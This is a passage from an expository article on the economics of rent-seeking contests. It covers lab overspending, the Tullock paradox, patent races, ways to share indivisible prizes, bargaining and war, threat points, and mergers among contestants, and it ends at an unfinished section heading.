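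Another explanation is that people enjoy winning. If winning is worth w to a player on top of the prize, the player behaves as if the prize were V + w. To produce the median excess of 72 percent alone, the pleasure of winning a prize of 100 would have to be worth 72. Sheremeta measured this pleasure by asking people to compete for a prize of zero, and more than 40 percent spent money on it. In the experiment by Cason and colleagues, almost 60 percent did so, and those who spent the most on the worthless prize also tried harder for the real one. But the students who spent nothing on it still exceeded the equilibrium effort in the lottery by about 12, compared with 16 for all students. By this measure, joy of winning explains about a quarter of the excess. This may be an overestimate, because some students may have bid for the worthless prize out of confusion or because they thought the experimenter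 expected it.

Spite could have a larger effect. Spending more lowers the rival's chance of winning, which helps a player who wants to earn more than the rival. If both players care only about the difference between their earnings, each will spend 50 on a prize of 100, so their combined spending will equal the prize. Sheremeta cites an experiment in which 67 percent of participants made choices consistent with a concern for relative earnings. Cason and colleagues tested for spite directly by asking students to choose between $2 each for themselves and another person, or $2 for themselves and only $1 for the other. The 15 percent who chose the second option put slightly less effort than average into the lottery, and the study found no significant link between contest effort and concern for other people's earnings.

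Newer work suggests other causes of overspending. Sheremeta's 2018 review identifies impulsiveness, measured with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, as perhaps one of the most important. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) shows that players who overestimate the effect of their own effort can together spend more than the prize is worth. Overconfidence always draws more entrants into a contest, but greater overconfidence raises effort only when it is mild relative to the number of players, and lowers effort when it is strong.

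Firms that keep overspending may go bankrupt, a risk that students in laboratory contests don't face. In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) imitated this risk by replacing participants based on their performance, and found that competition became less intense. Established firms may therefore overspend less than the laboratory results suggest.

### The Tullock paradox

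Even without overspending, two equal firms competing for a privilege worth 1 billion should spend 500 million between them if r = 1. Real lobbies typically spend little compared with what they stand to gain, which economists call the Tullock paradox. Cornes and Hartley (2002) recount in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* that Tullock himself objected that the theory of complete dissipation could explain too much, and gave examples of rents that attracted far less spending than they were worth.

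Some of the spending may be hidden. Hillman and Long point out that data are scarce and that people may deny having sought favours. A register of lobbyists would miss much of what Krueger's firms spent on moving offices to the capital and hiring officials' relatives. Leppälä (2021), in *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest*, notes that indirect estimates of rent seeking consistently exceed direct ones. Hidden spending could explain the gap, but so could indirect estimates based on models that predict too much spending. Stricter disclosure rules would help to tell these explanations apart, because if spending is hidden, the recorded amounts should jump while the favours stay the same.

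Risk aversion also lowers spending, because effort is a certain loss and the prize only a possible gain. The students whom Cason and colleagues classed as risk-averse exerted roughly 3 to 6 units less effort than the others. But the effect is small unless the prize is large compared with the contestant's wealth. Suppose a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to two rivals whether they are rich or poor. If each owns 100 and the prize is 100, each will spend about 22 instead of 25. If each owns only 10, each will spend about 6, and their combined spending falls from 45 to 12 percent of the prize. Risk aversion might thus explain why a small family firm spends little on a huge contract. It is a weaker explanation for a corporation whose many shareholders each bear a small part of the loss.

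A lack of serious rivals could have a similar effect. Cornes and Hartley show that when one of two rivals gets a times as much influence as the other from each unit spent, and r = 1, they burn the fraction

2a / (1 + a)²

of the prize. To bring the figure down to 2 percent, one firm's money would have to be about 98 times as effective as the other's, so spending this low should go with winners whom everybody could have named in advance.

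This explanation must account for why more strong rivals do not enter. Suppose that access to the officials who award a privilege worth 100 costs 25. Two firms will enter, because a third would reduce each firm's expected gain from the contest to 11.1, which is less than the cost of access. Together the two firms spend 50 on the contest and another 50 on access, which uses up the whole prize. Cornes and Hartley prove that when entry costs are small, firms spend almost the entire prize on entry and the contest combined. Counting only lobbying fees would leave out what firms spend to gain access.

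Free riding may also explain the paradox, since each firm in an industry can rely on the others to pay for lobbying. If so, an industry with one dominant firm should spend much more, relative to the total gain, than an industry with a hundred small ones. Laboratory experiments give this explanation little support. Sheremeta's 2018 review reports even more overspending in contests between groups than between individuals, and larger groups usually win even where theory predicts that free riding will make them lose. But experimental groups are tiny compared with an industry, and their members may feel a loyalty to each other that firms do not.

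Leppälä offers a different explanation, that lobbies often want different favours, so one lobby's success need not shut out the others. In this model, a lobby wins its favour if its performance comes within a set fraction of the best. Suppose that four lobbies each want a favour worth 100 and that r = 1. If only the best can win, each spends 18.75, and their total spending of 75 is 75 percent of the value of the one favour awarded. If the rule is relaxed so that two lobbies win on average, each spends 25. Total spending rises to 100 but falls to 50 percent of the value of the favours awarded. Spending can therefore be a smaller share of the prizes even when more is wasted.

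### Small prizes and large ones

The explanations for overspending in the laboratory do not explain restraint in the field, and most explanations for restraint make the laboratory results harder to understand. In *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022) explain both overspending and restraint with the single assumption that each additional unit of a prize is worth less to the winner than the one before.

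If two rivals value a prize at ten times its square root, measured in units of effort, a prize of 4 is worth 20 to each, a prize of 100 is worth 100, and a prize of 10,000 is worth 1,000. The table shows their total spending as a percentage of the prize's face value when r = 1.

| Prize | Winner takes all | Prize shared in proportion to effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250% | 177% |
| 100 | 50% | 35% |
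| 10,000 | 5% | 3.5% |

Sharing the prize reduces spending in this example, but the effect depends on the number of rivals. With four rivals, spending is the same in both contests. With nine, it is 50% higher in the share contest than in the winner-take-all contest, because each rival gets only a small slice and people value the first units of the prize most. Dickson and colleagues conclude that neither contest is more wasteful in general.

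Their assumption differs from ordinary risk aversion, which concerns what a contestant has left after paying for the effort. Ordinary risk aversion makes no difference in a share contest, because the outcome involves no risk. The rivals who own 100 each would each spend 25 for a share of a prize of 100, but only 22 for a chance to win all of it.

The assumption is plausible when effort takes the form of time or trouble and the prize is money or policy. It fits laboratory contests less well, since participants pay for effort in the same currency as the prize and have little reason to value a dollar won above a dollar spent. The small size of laboratory prizes therefore probably does not explain most of the overspending there.

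### Effort that leaves something behind

These figures count all effort as waste, although in many contests some of it has value. Sheremeta lists cases where effort benefits someone other than the winner: employees who compete for promotion produce more for their firm, athletes entertain spectators, and people who buy charity lottery tickets fund the charity. Firms that compete for a market by cutting prices or improving their products also benefit their customers. In such contests, the social loss is the cost of the effort minus its value to others, so the loss can be negative.

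A sponsor who wants effort may do better by sharing the prize. *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports an experiment in which proportional prizes attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement than a single prize for the winner. Weaker contestants were more willing to enter, and stronger ones performed just as well.

Patent races combine productive effort with waste. The three companies in Tullock's patent story mostly duplicated each other's work, but where researchers try different approaches, a second laboratory may bring the invention forward. Suppose that a patent will be worth 100 on the day of the invention, that the interest rate is 5 percent a year, and that each unit a firm spends on research at the start adds one percentage point a year to its chance of success. If X is the total spending of all firms,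 the expected gain of a firm that spends x is

100 × x / (X + 5) − x

This is Tullock's formula with r = 1, except for the 5, which comes from the interest rate. A delay lowers the value of the prize and has the same effect as an extra rival that always spends 5.

With two firms, each spends 24.8 in equilibrium, and the invention takes two years on average. Suppose the invention is worth exactly as much to society as the patent is to its holder. Society benefits from an early invention, but it does not matter to society which firm makes it, so the best total spending for society is only 17.4, with an average wait of nearly six years. In the race, the two firms together spend about half the value of the prize, but the net benefit to society falls only from 60 to 41 because the invention arrives sooner.

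Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) explains the excess in a more general model. Each firm counts the whole prize as its gain from winning, although part of this gain is taken from rivals that would otherwise have made the same discovery a little later. For a given number of firms, each therefore invests more than is best for society, and free entry can then bring in too many firms. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), also found that competition for a patent can lead to too much research.

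An inventor rarely captures the full value of an invention, because customers and later inventors benefit too. In the example with two firms, racing leads them to spend too much only if the invention is worth less to society than about six times the value of the patent. If it is worth 1,000 to society and the patent is still worth 100, the best total spending for society is about 66, and the two firms spend too little even when they race. They could raise their joint expected gain from 41 to 60 by agreeing that only one of them will do the research and pay the other a share. The invention would then arrive almost four years later, and society's net benefit would fall by about 100.

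## Ways to share a prize that cannot be cut

Rivals might fail to divide a prize beforehand because it seems impossible to divide. A government issues a single licence, a country has a single throne, and two heirs may inherit a single Picasso. Economists call a prize indivisible if nobody can cut it, physically or legally, into parts that the rivals could hold separately. Young (1994), in *Dividing the Indivisible*, notes that the word is usually an exaggeration. The heirs could saw the Picasso in half, and when India and Pakistan divided the property of British India in 1947, Pakistan got A to K of one dictionary and India got the rest. People call a thing indivisible when cutting it would destroy much of its value.

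### The prize and the rule for awarding it

Indivisibility is a property of the prize and winner-take-all is a rule for awarding it, so either can occur without the other. The teacher offered the whole $100 to the highest bidder but could easily have split it into ten-dollar bills. Officials can give an import quota to one firm or divide it among many. The Picasso is indivisible, but a court could order the heirs to sell it and share the money.

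Risk-neutral rivals spend as much for a share of a prize as for the same chance of winning all of it, because the payoff p × V − x is the same in both contests. For example, if two firms spend 30 and 20 on a prize of 100 and r = 1, the first gains 30 on average in either contest. Cason and colleagues use this equivalence to treat the two contests in one model. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) notes that it also holds when the reward depends on how many battlefields a rival wins.

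Rivals spend because spending improves their prospects, whether they are competing for a whole prize or for shares of a divisible one, so indivisibility alone does not create the waste. If two rivals agree to take half each regardless of what either spends, neither has a reason to spend anything.

The equivalence breaks down if the rivals dislike risk. In *Optimality of Winner-Take-All Contests*, Liu and Treich (2019) study players who are risk-averse and prudent, which in economics means that they save more when their future income is less certain. Liu and Treich replace one draw for the whole prize with several independent draws for smaller prizes, all based on the same effort. As the number of draws grows, luck evens out and the contest approaches a share contest. In the earlier example of two risk-averse rivals who own 100 each, replacing the single draw for 100 with two draws for 50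 raises each rival's effort from about 22 to about 24, close to the 25 of a share contest. Despite the extra effort, both rivals are better off in the share contest, where each ends up with 125 for certain. The single draw leaves each with about 178 or 78, a gamble that they value the same as a certain 117.

### Four devices

Rivals who want to share an indivisible prize must divide its value while leaving the prize whole. Young lists eight ways of dealing with such a prize, including giving it away and awarding it to the person with the strongest claim. The table shows four ways to divide the value of a prize worth 100 between rivals A and B, 60 to 40.

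| Device | How A gets 60 and B gets 40 |
|---|---|
| Side payment | A takes the prize and pays B 40 to withdraw |
| Costless lottery | A random draw gives A the whole prize with a 60 percent chance and B with a 40 percent chance |
| Joint ownership | A and B own the prize together, and A receives 60 percent of what it earns |
| Taking turns | A holds the prize for three years in every five, and B for two |

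A side payment works only if the payer can afford it, the other rival will accept something else in place of the prize, and both have some idea of what the prize is worth. If valuing the painting is difficult, one heir can name a price for half of it and the other can decide whether to pay or receive that price, just as one child cuts a cake and the other chooses. States have also made side payments. Fearon notes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war. Young's example is the Camp David agreement, under which Israel returned the Sinai to Egypt in exchange for concessions that included diplomatic recognition.

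A side payment allows the rival that values the prize most to take it. If one firm could earn 100 from a licence and the other only 50, a coin toss would give them a combined 75 on average. If the first firm instead takes the licence and pays the second to withdraw, their combined earnings are 100.

A lottery awards the whole prize by a random draw, without a contest. It takes no money, and the rivals need not agree on what the prize is worth, but they must agree on the odds, trust the draw and accept the result. According to Fearon, Mafia dons have apparently avoided costly wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. But lotteries are rare where much is at stake. Jon Elster said in a Tanner Lecture in the late 1980s that people largely see deciding by lot as a curiosity, and that the only sustained study he knew of was Thomas Gataker's, from 1619.

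Joint ownership suits a prize that earns money, such as a licence, because money divides easily. Two firms could set up a company to hold the licence and split its profits. Both would need to be able to check the accounts, since a partner who runs the business can hide profits. Heirs who only want to look at their painting could hang it on the staircase between their apartments. They could also sell it and divide the money, although Young knew of no two countries that had done this with disputed territory.

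Taking turns requires a prize that lasts and a holder who will hand it over on time. Going first is an advantage because early profits are worth more than later ones. Suppose a ten-year licence earns the same amount each year and the interest rate is 5 percent. If two firms alternate year by year, the first gets 51 percent of the value. If each holds the licence for five years, the first gets 56 percent. Shorter turns are fairer and leave the waiting firm with less to lose if the other refuses to hand over the licence, but they require more handovers, each of which may be costly.

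Some prizes lose their value when people take turns holding them. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon observes that the candidates could in principle have taken turns, with one reigning for more years than the other, but that this would have violated so many conventions that it was politically unworkable.

### Powell's argument about the lottery

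Fearon asks why states fight when both would be better off agreeing to the likely result and saving the cost of the war. In his example, two states can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

Now suppose that the $100 is a single banknote that nobody can exchange for smaller ones. A state that goes without it gets nothing, but it can expect $30 from fighting, so neither will simply let the other have it. Fearon concluded that indivisibility could in principle explain a war between rational states. He doubted that it often did, because most disputes involve several issues and because states can pay each other, draw lots or alternate. When they do none of these things, he thought, the cause is probably something like domestic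 politics rather than the nature of the prize.

Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), rejects even the claim about principle. Suppose that two states, A and B, want a territory that only one of them can hold. If they fight, A will win with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the war will destroy a fifth of the territory's value. War is then a lottery for a damaged territory. If the intact territory is worth 1, A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from a war and B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

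Suppose next that the states draw lots at the same odds. A can expect 0.6 and B 0.4, because the draw destroys nothing. Compared with war, A gains 0.12 and B gains 0.08, which together equal the fifth of the value that the war would have destroyed.

The odds of the draw need not match those of the war exactly. A prefers the draw to war if A's chance of winning the draw is above 48 percent, and B prefers it if A's chance is below 68 percent. Every draw between these limits is in the bargaining range, the set of agreements that every rival prefers to what it expects without an agreement. The range is as wide as the fraction of value that fighting destroys, so it exists whenever fighting destroys any value.

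The argument holds however complicated the dispute is, because any fight gives each side some probability of winning and some expected loss from fighting, and a random draw with the same probabilities avoids that loss. It holds even for leaders who enjoy gambling, since the draw offers them the same gamble without the loss. Fearon thought the bargaining range might vanish in this case.

The same reasoning applies to lobbying. A firm that values a licence at 100 and faces a rival that values it at 40 would rather compete than toss a fair coin, as an earlier example showed. But if the two firms draw lots using their odds of winning the contest, about 71 to 29, the stronger firm can expect 71 instead of the 51 it would gain from competing, and the weaker one can expect 11 instead of 3.

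Powell assumes that both sides agree on the odds of winning a war. If each thinks itself 70 percent likely to win, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no lottery can give both more than that. But the same disagreement would also prevent them from dividing a divisible prize, so it does not show that indivisibility is a separate cause of war.

If a bargaining range always exists, something other than indivisibility must explain why the rivals fight. Powell argues that they fight because they cannot commit to accepting the result of the draw. This makes indivisibility a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit all sides but some side would later gain by breaking it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides from 2023, still lists indivisible goods as a separate cause of war.

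Skaperdas (2006) keeps more of the older view. *Bargaining versus Fighting* argues that rivals will fight over a completely indivisible object unless one can compensate the other. Compensation fails if there is no money or substitute for it, if the side that should pay has too little, or if the other side will not exchange the object for anything. Skaperdas suggests that intruders in earlier times may often have gone to war because rulers lacked the gold to buy them off. But a lottery requires no payment, so a lack of gold does not remove the bargaining range that Powell describes. Only the refusal to exchange could also prevent a lottery, if a side objects to putting its claim at risk by agreement.

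Skaperdas also treats indivisibility as an extreme case of increasing returns, in which the whole is worth more than the sum of its parts. Suppose a valley with a single irrigation system is worth 100, while each half alone is worth 30. If two equally strong states would destroy a fifth of the valley's value by fighting over it, each can expect 40 from war, so both prefer war to partition. A coin toss for the whole valley is worth 50 to each, and so is joint ownership.

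### Rivals who will not leave it to chance

Powell's comparison assumes that rivals care about who gets the prize and what they give up for it, but not about how the winner is chosen. The 1947 division of property between India and Pakistan suggests that they care about the method too. The Viceroy's stables held six carriages trimmed in gold and six trimmed in silver, and Peter Howes, the British officer in charge, tossed a coin for them to keep the sets intact. India won the gold ones. Only the coachman's posthorn remained. Another toss was the obvious way to settle it, but the Pakistani representative was already fuming, so Howes kept the horn himself.

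Young attributes the rarity of lotteries to most people's dislike of risk. This can explain why heirs sell a painting instead of tossing a coin for it, but not why anyone would choose a war or a lawsuit over a draw at the same odds, because these are just as risky and cost more. Young also mentions envy and regret, which come closer to explaining that choice. Losers may resent a coin toss more than a defeat, and a leader may find a toss harder to justify at home.

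A survey in Austria on where to put a hazardous waste facility found similar reluctance. Young reports that 62 percent of respondents thought a lottery among equally qualified communities inappropriate, while 93 percent approved of some form of compensation. Respondents were not asked whether they would prefer a lottery to a long and costly fight, so the survey shows only that lotteries are unpopular compared with other peaceful methods.

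Dislike of chance closes the bargaining range only if it is strong enough. In Powell's example with p = 0.6, a draw with the same odds as the war leaves A better off than fighting by 0.12 and B by 0.08. Both still prefer the draw unless one of them would give up more than their own gain to avoid it.

Rivals can also do without a lottery if they accept a reason to give one of them the whole prize. In the early twentieth century, several countries claimed the Arctic archipelago of Spitsbergen, and a 1920 treaty gave it to Norway, mainly because Norway was closest. According to Young, the others accepted this because an unresolved dispute would have been much worse for them than getting nothing.

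### Sacred claims

Claims to sacred places are harder to settle, because believers may refuse all four devices. Dumper writes in *Managing Contested Holy Sites* that holy sites, unlike farmland or mineral deposits, cannot be exchanged, divided or compensated for, and cites the political scientist Ron Hassner, who calls them "non-fungible". Hassner argues that people often see such places as inherently indivisible, and that other territory can come to seem indivisible as a dispute drags on. Monica Toft uses the indivisibility of territory to explain ethnic violence.

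In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), Stacie Goddard argues that whether territory appears indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims during negotiations. Leaders choose justifications to gain a bargaining advantage, but these may win over some groups and alienate others until neither side can recognise the other's claim as legitimate. A summary of Goddard's later book in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009) calls indivisible territory a social construct and lists Jerusalem, Northern Ireland, Kashmir and Taiwan as places where people wrongly think indivisibility is inevitable. Toft responds that indivisibility created by people has the same effect as natural indivisibility, unless they can easily undo it.

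In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Sosis finds more room for compromise over land than over shrines or holy objects. A shrine has clear boundaries, but believers' idea of a sacred land is abstract and may bear little resemblance to the actual territory, so they can keep the idea whole while giving up part of the territory. From 1972, successive Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet Israel transferred governance of Gaza to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and dismantled its settlements there in 2005. Sosis also cites research in which symbolic concessions of little economic value, such as apologies, mattered greatly to the parties to a conflict, so a side payment that fails as money may succeed in another form.

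Powell grants that states may bargain harder over some issues than others, but denies that this explains war. A state that fights for a holy city also risks losing it. In the example, B has a 60 percent chance of losing the war, and however highly it values the city, drawing lots at the same odds would give it the same 40 percent chance of winning. The argument fails only if agreeing to the risk is itself a betrayal, so that believers can forgive a leader who loses the city in battle but not one who stakes it on a draw. They would then no longer see the draw and the war as the same gamble, and the bargaining range may be empty.

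### A loser who refuses the result

Powell stresses that the loser of the lottery may not accept the result. He compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute. If both parties have about the same chance before an arbitrator as in court, arbitration saves them money, but only if it is binding, because otherwise the loser can go to court anyway.

In the example, the loser of the draw gets nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.32 to B or 0.48 to A. Unless the penalty for refusing the result, through a court, a forfeited deposit or a damaged reputation, is greater than that, the loser will fight. If both sides foresee a fight, they gain nothing by holding the draw.

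A lottery is especially prone to this problem because it leaves one side with nothing to lose. Payments spread over time are more likely to keep the peace. Suppose A holds the territory and pays B 40 percent of the yearly proceeds. B receives 0.4 of the total value if it keeps the peace, and can expect only 0.32 if it attacks. A keeps 0.6 if it goes on paying, and can expect 0.48 if it stops and B attacks. A single advance payment would not restrain B in the same way, because B could take the money and attack anyway. But even yearly payments keep the peace only while the odds of winning a war stay about the same, and Powell shows that a large, rapid shift in power can make one side prefer to fight at once.

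## Which splits every rival would accept

A rival's threat point is what it expects to get, net of effort, if there is no agreement. In Powell's example of a war over territory, the threat points were 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B, and both sides preferred any deal that gave each more than its threat point. The equilibrium formulas give the threat points for contests over licences, patents and other prizes, provided that the rivals keep their deal.

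### Two equal rivals

Two equal firms that compete for a licence worth 100 with r = 1 each spend 25 and expect to gain 25. Neither will accept less than 25 in a deal, so the bargaining range for either firm's share runs from 25 to 75. The width of this range, 50, equals the total the two firms would have spent on competing, just as the range in Powell's example was as wide as the loss from war.

| Decisiveness (r) | Threat point of each | Shares that both would accept | Effort saved by a deal |
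|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 to 62.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 to 75 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 to 87.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 |

The range of acceptable splits widens as the contest becomes more wasteful. At r = 2 each firm expects nothing from competing, so it would rather take a share of 1 than compete for the whole licence. The same is true of the all-pay auction, in which two equal rivals together spend the full value of the prize on average. In Hirshleifer's peaceful equilibrium, neither side spends anything and each already expects 50, so an even split is the only one both would accept, and an agreement saves nothing.

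A wide range of acceptable splits makes some agreement attractive but does not determine which one. At r = 2, both firms would prefer either a 99 to 1 or a 1 to 99 split to the contest, so they have a lot to bargain over.

Overspending and risk aversion widen the range further. Laboratory participants who overspent by the median amount would each spend 43 on a prize of 100 and expect to gain only 7. If they foresaw their overspending, they should accept any share from 7 to 93. The risk-averse rivals in the earlier example, who own 100 each, value the contest at no more than a certain gain of about 17, so any certain share from 17 to 83 would suit them both.

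### When one side is stronger

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *Parity Promotes Peace*, work out what happens when one side's effort counts for more than the other's. Let each unit that the stronger side spends count as much as a units spent by the weaker side. With r = 1, the stronger side wins with probability

p_1 = a × x_1 / (a × x_1 + x_2)

As in a contest between equals, each side adds effort until x equals V × p × (1 − p). The two chances add up to 1, so p × (1 − p) is the same for both sides, and both spend the same amount. With equal efforts, the stronger side wins with probability a/(1 + a), and each side spends V × a/(1 + a)². Subtracting this effort from each side's expected prize gives the threat points:

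stronger side: V × a² / (1 + a)²

weaker side: V × 1 / (1 + a)²

Each side's threat point is the prize multiplied by the square of its chance of winning. A side with an 80 percent chance of winning a prize of 100, for example, expects to gain 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64.

| Strength ratio (a) | Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's threat point | Weaker side's threat point | Effort saved by a deal |
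|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 36 | 16 | 48 |
| 2 | 67% | 44.4 | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| 2.41 | 71% | 50 | 8.6 | 41.4 |
| 4 | 80% | 64 | 4 | 32 |
| 9 | 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 |

The weaker side always prefers a fair coin toss to the contest, because the toss is worth 50 and its threat point is never above 25. The stronger side prefers the toss only while its own threat point is below 50. That threat point reaches 50 when a is 1 + √2 (about 2.41), where the stronger side would win the contest about 71 percent of the time. Corchón gives the same threshold for rivals that are equally strong but value the prize differently.

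Kimbrough and colleagues, who also tested this prediction in the laboratory, begin with Nietzsche's remark that justice originates among parties of approximately equal power. They suggest that the oracle at Delphi illustrates it. City-states asked the oracle yes-or-no political questions and accepted answers that were close to random. A state much stronger than its neighbours had less reason to accept such answers, and the oracle had lost its political role by the third century BCE, after Greece had become unified. Many other things changed in Greece over those centuries, so the example illustrates the model more than it supports it.

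Beyond the threshold, both sides can still gain from a deal, but only an unequal one. With a = 4, the contest would leave the stronger side with 64 and the weaker side with 4, and the two sides would spend the other 32 competing. Both do better with any lottery that gives the stronger side between a 64 and a 96 percent chance, or with a deal in which the stronger side takes the licence and pays the other between 4 and 36. If they divide the saving of 32 equally, they end up with 80 and 20, which are also their odds in the contest. This is true for every value of a when r = 1, because both sides would have spent the same amount, and a draw at the contest's odds saves each of them that amount.

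In this model, the obstacle to a settlement between unequal rivals is a rule that they must be treated equally. If custom or law permits only a fair coin toss or equal shares, the side with an 80 percent chance of winning will compete, even though the contest wastes a third of the prize.

Kimbrough and colleagues note that both sides will choose a draw even if they must pay for it, as long as each pays less than it gains. With a = 1.5, a fair toss is worth 14 more than the contest to the stronger side and 34 more to the weaker side, so both would accept an arbitrator's fee of 10 each. If the fee were 20 each, the stronger side would prefer the contest unless the weaker side paid part of the stronger side's fee.

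If the two firms value the licence differently, a side payment can gain them more than the effort it saves. In the earlier example with valuations of 100 and 50 and r = 1, the first firm expects 44.4 from the contest and the second 5.6. Both are therefore better off if the first pays the second any amount between 5.6 and 55.6 to withdraw. Their joint gain is 50, of which 33.3 is saved effort. The rest comes from the licence always going to the firm that can earn more from it.

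### When both expect to win

The rivals act on the threat points they believe they have. Suppose two firms are equally strong, but each is convinced that its own effort counts four times as much as the other's. Each expects to win 80 percent of the time, for a net gain of 64. Together they demand at least 128 from a prize of 100, so no split or lottery can satisfy both.

So they compete, and each spends 16, the equilibrium amount for a = 4. Because they are equal, each wins half the time and gains 34 on average, while an even split would have given each of them 50. Their false confidence reduces their spending, since firms that knew they were equal would spend 25 each, but it also rules out an agreement that would have avoided the spending altogether.

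Milder optimism leaves room for a deal. Each firm's threat point is the square of its believed chance of winning, so the demands exceed the prize only if the two squares add up to more than 1. If both firms think they will win 60 percent of the time, they demand 36 each, and 28 remains to be divided. If both think 70 percent, they demand 49 each, and only 2 remains. If one thinks 80 percent and the other 60, the only acceptable split is 64 to 36.

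The more a contest would waste, the more optimistic rivals can be and still agree on a split. In Powell's example, war always destroys a fifth of the prize, so no split is acceptable to both sides if each thinks it has more than a 62.5 percent chance of winning. In Tullock's contest with r = 1, the limit is about 71 percent.

Rivals could remove such disagreements by sharing what they know, but they have reasons not to. Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015) study firms with private information about the value of winning a contest, and find that a firm deciding alone always does better to keep its information to itself. If the value of winning depends on each firm's own circumstances, the whole industry may still agree to share information, which lowers expected effort. If the prize is worth the same to every firm and each has only its own estimate of that worth, no such agreement arises, and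 sharing would raise effort.

Their model concerns the value of the prize, but information about strength is also a problem. A firm whose real threat point is 25 would get a better share if its rival believed it was 64, so the rival has little reason to trust the firm's own claim. The rival would need evidence that a weak firm could not fake, such as a test or an outside audit.

### Deals among some of the rivals

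With more than two rivals, the threat points are lower and the possible savings are greater. Each of four equal rivals expects only 6.25 from a contest for 100 with r = 1, and together they spend 75. If all four agree to share the prize equally, each gets 25. Two firms may reach an agreement more easily than four, but the literature on mergers in contests shows that a deal between only two of the rivals can make them worse off.

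If two of the four rivals merge, three remain, and each expects 11.1. The merged pair is worse off, since its members previously expected 12.5 between them, while each outsider's expected gain rises from 6.25 to 11.1. The pair spends 22.2, down from the 37.5 its members spent in total, and the outsiders respond by raising their own effort from 18.75 each to 22.2.

| Firms that merge, out of four | Their joint gain if separate | Their joint gain if merged | Gain of each outsider (6.25 before) |
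|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | no outsiders |

Let k be the number of firms that join and m the number that stay out. The joiners' expected gain rises from k × V/(m + k)² to V/(m + 1)², and a little algebra shows that this is an improvement only if

k > m²

Joining is profitable when the outsiders number fewer than the square root of the joiners. A merger must include at least three firms out of four, four out of five, eight out of ten or 91 out of 100. In *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests*, Kräkel and Sliwka (2002) also find that every merger is profitable when there are up to three firms and only large ones are when there are more.

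The threshold is lower in more wasteful contests. *Merger in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2000) finds that the profitability of a merger depends on the contest's decisiveness, r, as well as on the number of contestants. When two of four firms merge, their joint gain rises from 3.1 to 5.6 percent of the prize if r = 1.25, and the merger is profitable for any r above about 1.09.

Kräkel and Sliwka describe another source of waste with the same effect. In their model, each firm's owner can pay the manager partly for sales, which makes managers spend more aggressively. With r = 1, each of four such firms expects only 2.5. If two of them merge, their joint gain rises from 5 to 6.7.

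Firms that cooperate must also decide whether to keep competing under several names. *Merger and Collusion in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2002) shows that the better choice depends on the shape of the contest success function. Under Tullock's formula with r = 0.5, each bid counts as the square root of the effort spent on it, so 8 spent on one bid counts as 2.8, while 4 spent on each of two bids counts as 4 in total. With r = 2, effort is squared, so the single bid counts as 64 and the two bids as 32 in total. Partners therefore do better to keep both bids when r is below 1 and to drop one when it is above 1.

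With four rivals and r = 0.5, the number of bids a pair of firms submits affects its profit. If the two firms merge into a single bidder, their joint gain falls from 31.3 to 22.2. If they coordinate their spending but keep two bids, it rises slightly, to 31.5, and the two outsiders gain more from this arrangement than the partners do. At r = 1, the pair's joint gain falls to 11.1 whether it submits one bid or two.

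### The advantage of staying out

Even a profitable merger may not happen, because each firm would rather stay out while the others merge. Suppose five equal firms compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1, and one tries to buy the other four. An owner who alone refuses to sell will face a single merged rival, in a contest worth 25 to each side. No owner will sell for less than that, so the buyer must pay 4 × 25 = 100, the full value of the prize, and is left with nothing. With four firms, the buyer pays 75 and keeps 25, which is more than the 6.25 it would get by competing. Kräkel and Sliwka find that when owners bid for one another's firms individually, no mergers take place in equilibrium if there are five or more firms.

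An agreement to share the prize has the same weakness. Five firms that divide it equally get 20 each, but a firm that stays out of the agreement while the other four compete as one can expect 25. All five can reason this way, and their demands add up to 125, which is more than the prize. As with mutual optimism, no split satisfies everybody, although here no firm is mistaken about the facts.

The problem disappears if the deal lapses as soon as anyone refuses. A firm that refuses then returns to the five-firm contest, which is worth 4 to it, so it would accept any share above 4. The buyer would need to pay the four firms only a little more than 16 in total. Kräkel and Sliwka consider a takeover offer with this condition.

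*Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests* (Sánchez-Pagés, 2007) proves a similar result for groups whose members each choose their own effort. Outsiders are always better off when two groups merge. If the rest of a group stays together after one member leaves, the only stable outcome is that everyone competes alone. If the group breaks up instead, larger groups can be stable, including a group of all the rivals, provided the prize does not lose too much value when more people share it.

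The threat to dissolve the group must be believable, which is hard because carrying it out would hurt the remaining firms as well as the one that refused. Once one of the five firms has refused, the other four expect a combined 25 if they stay united and only 16 if they split up.

### Alliances that stop short of a merger

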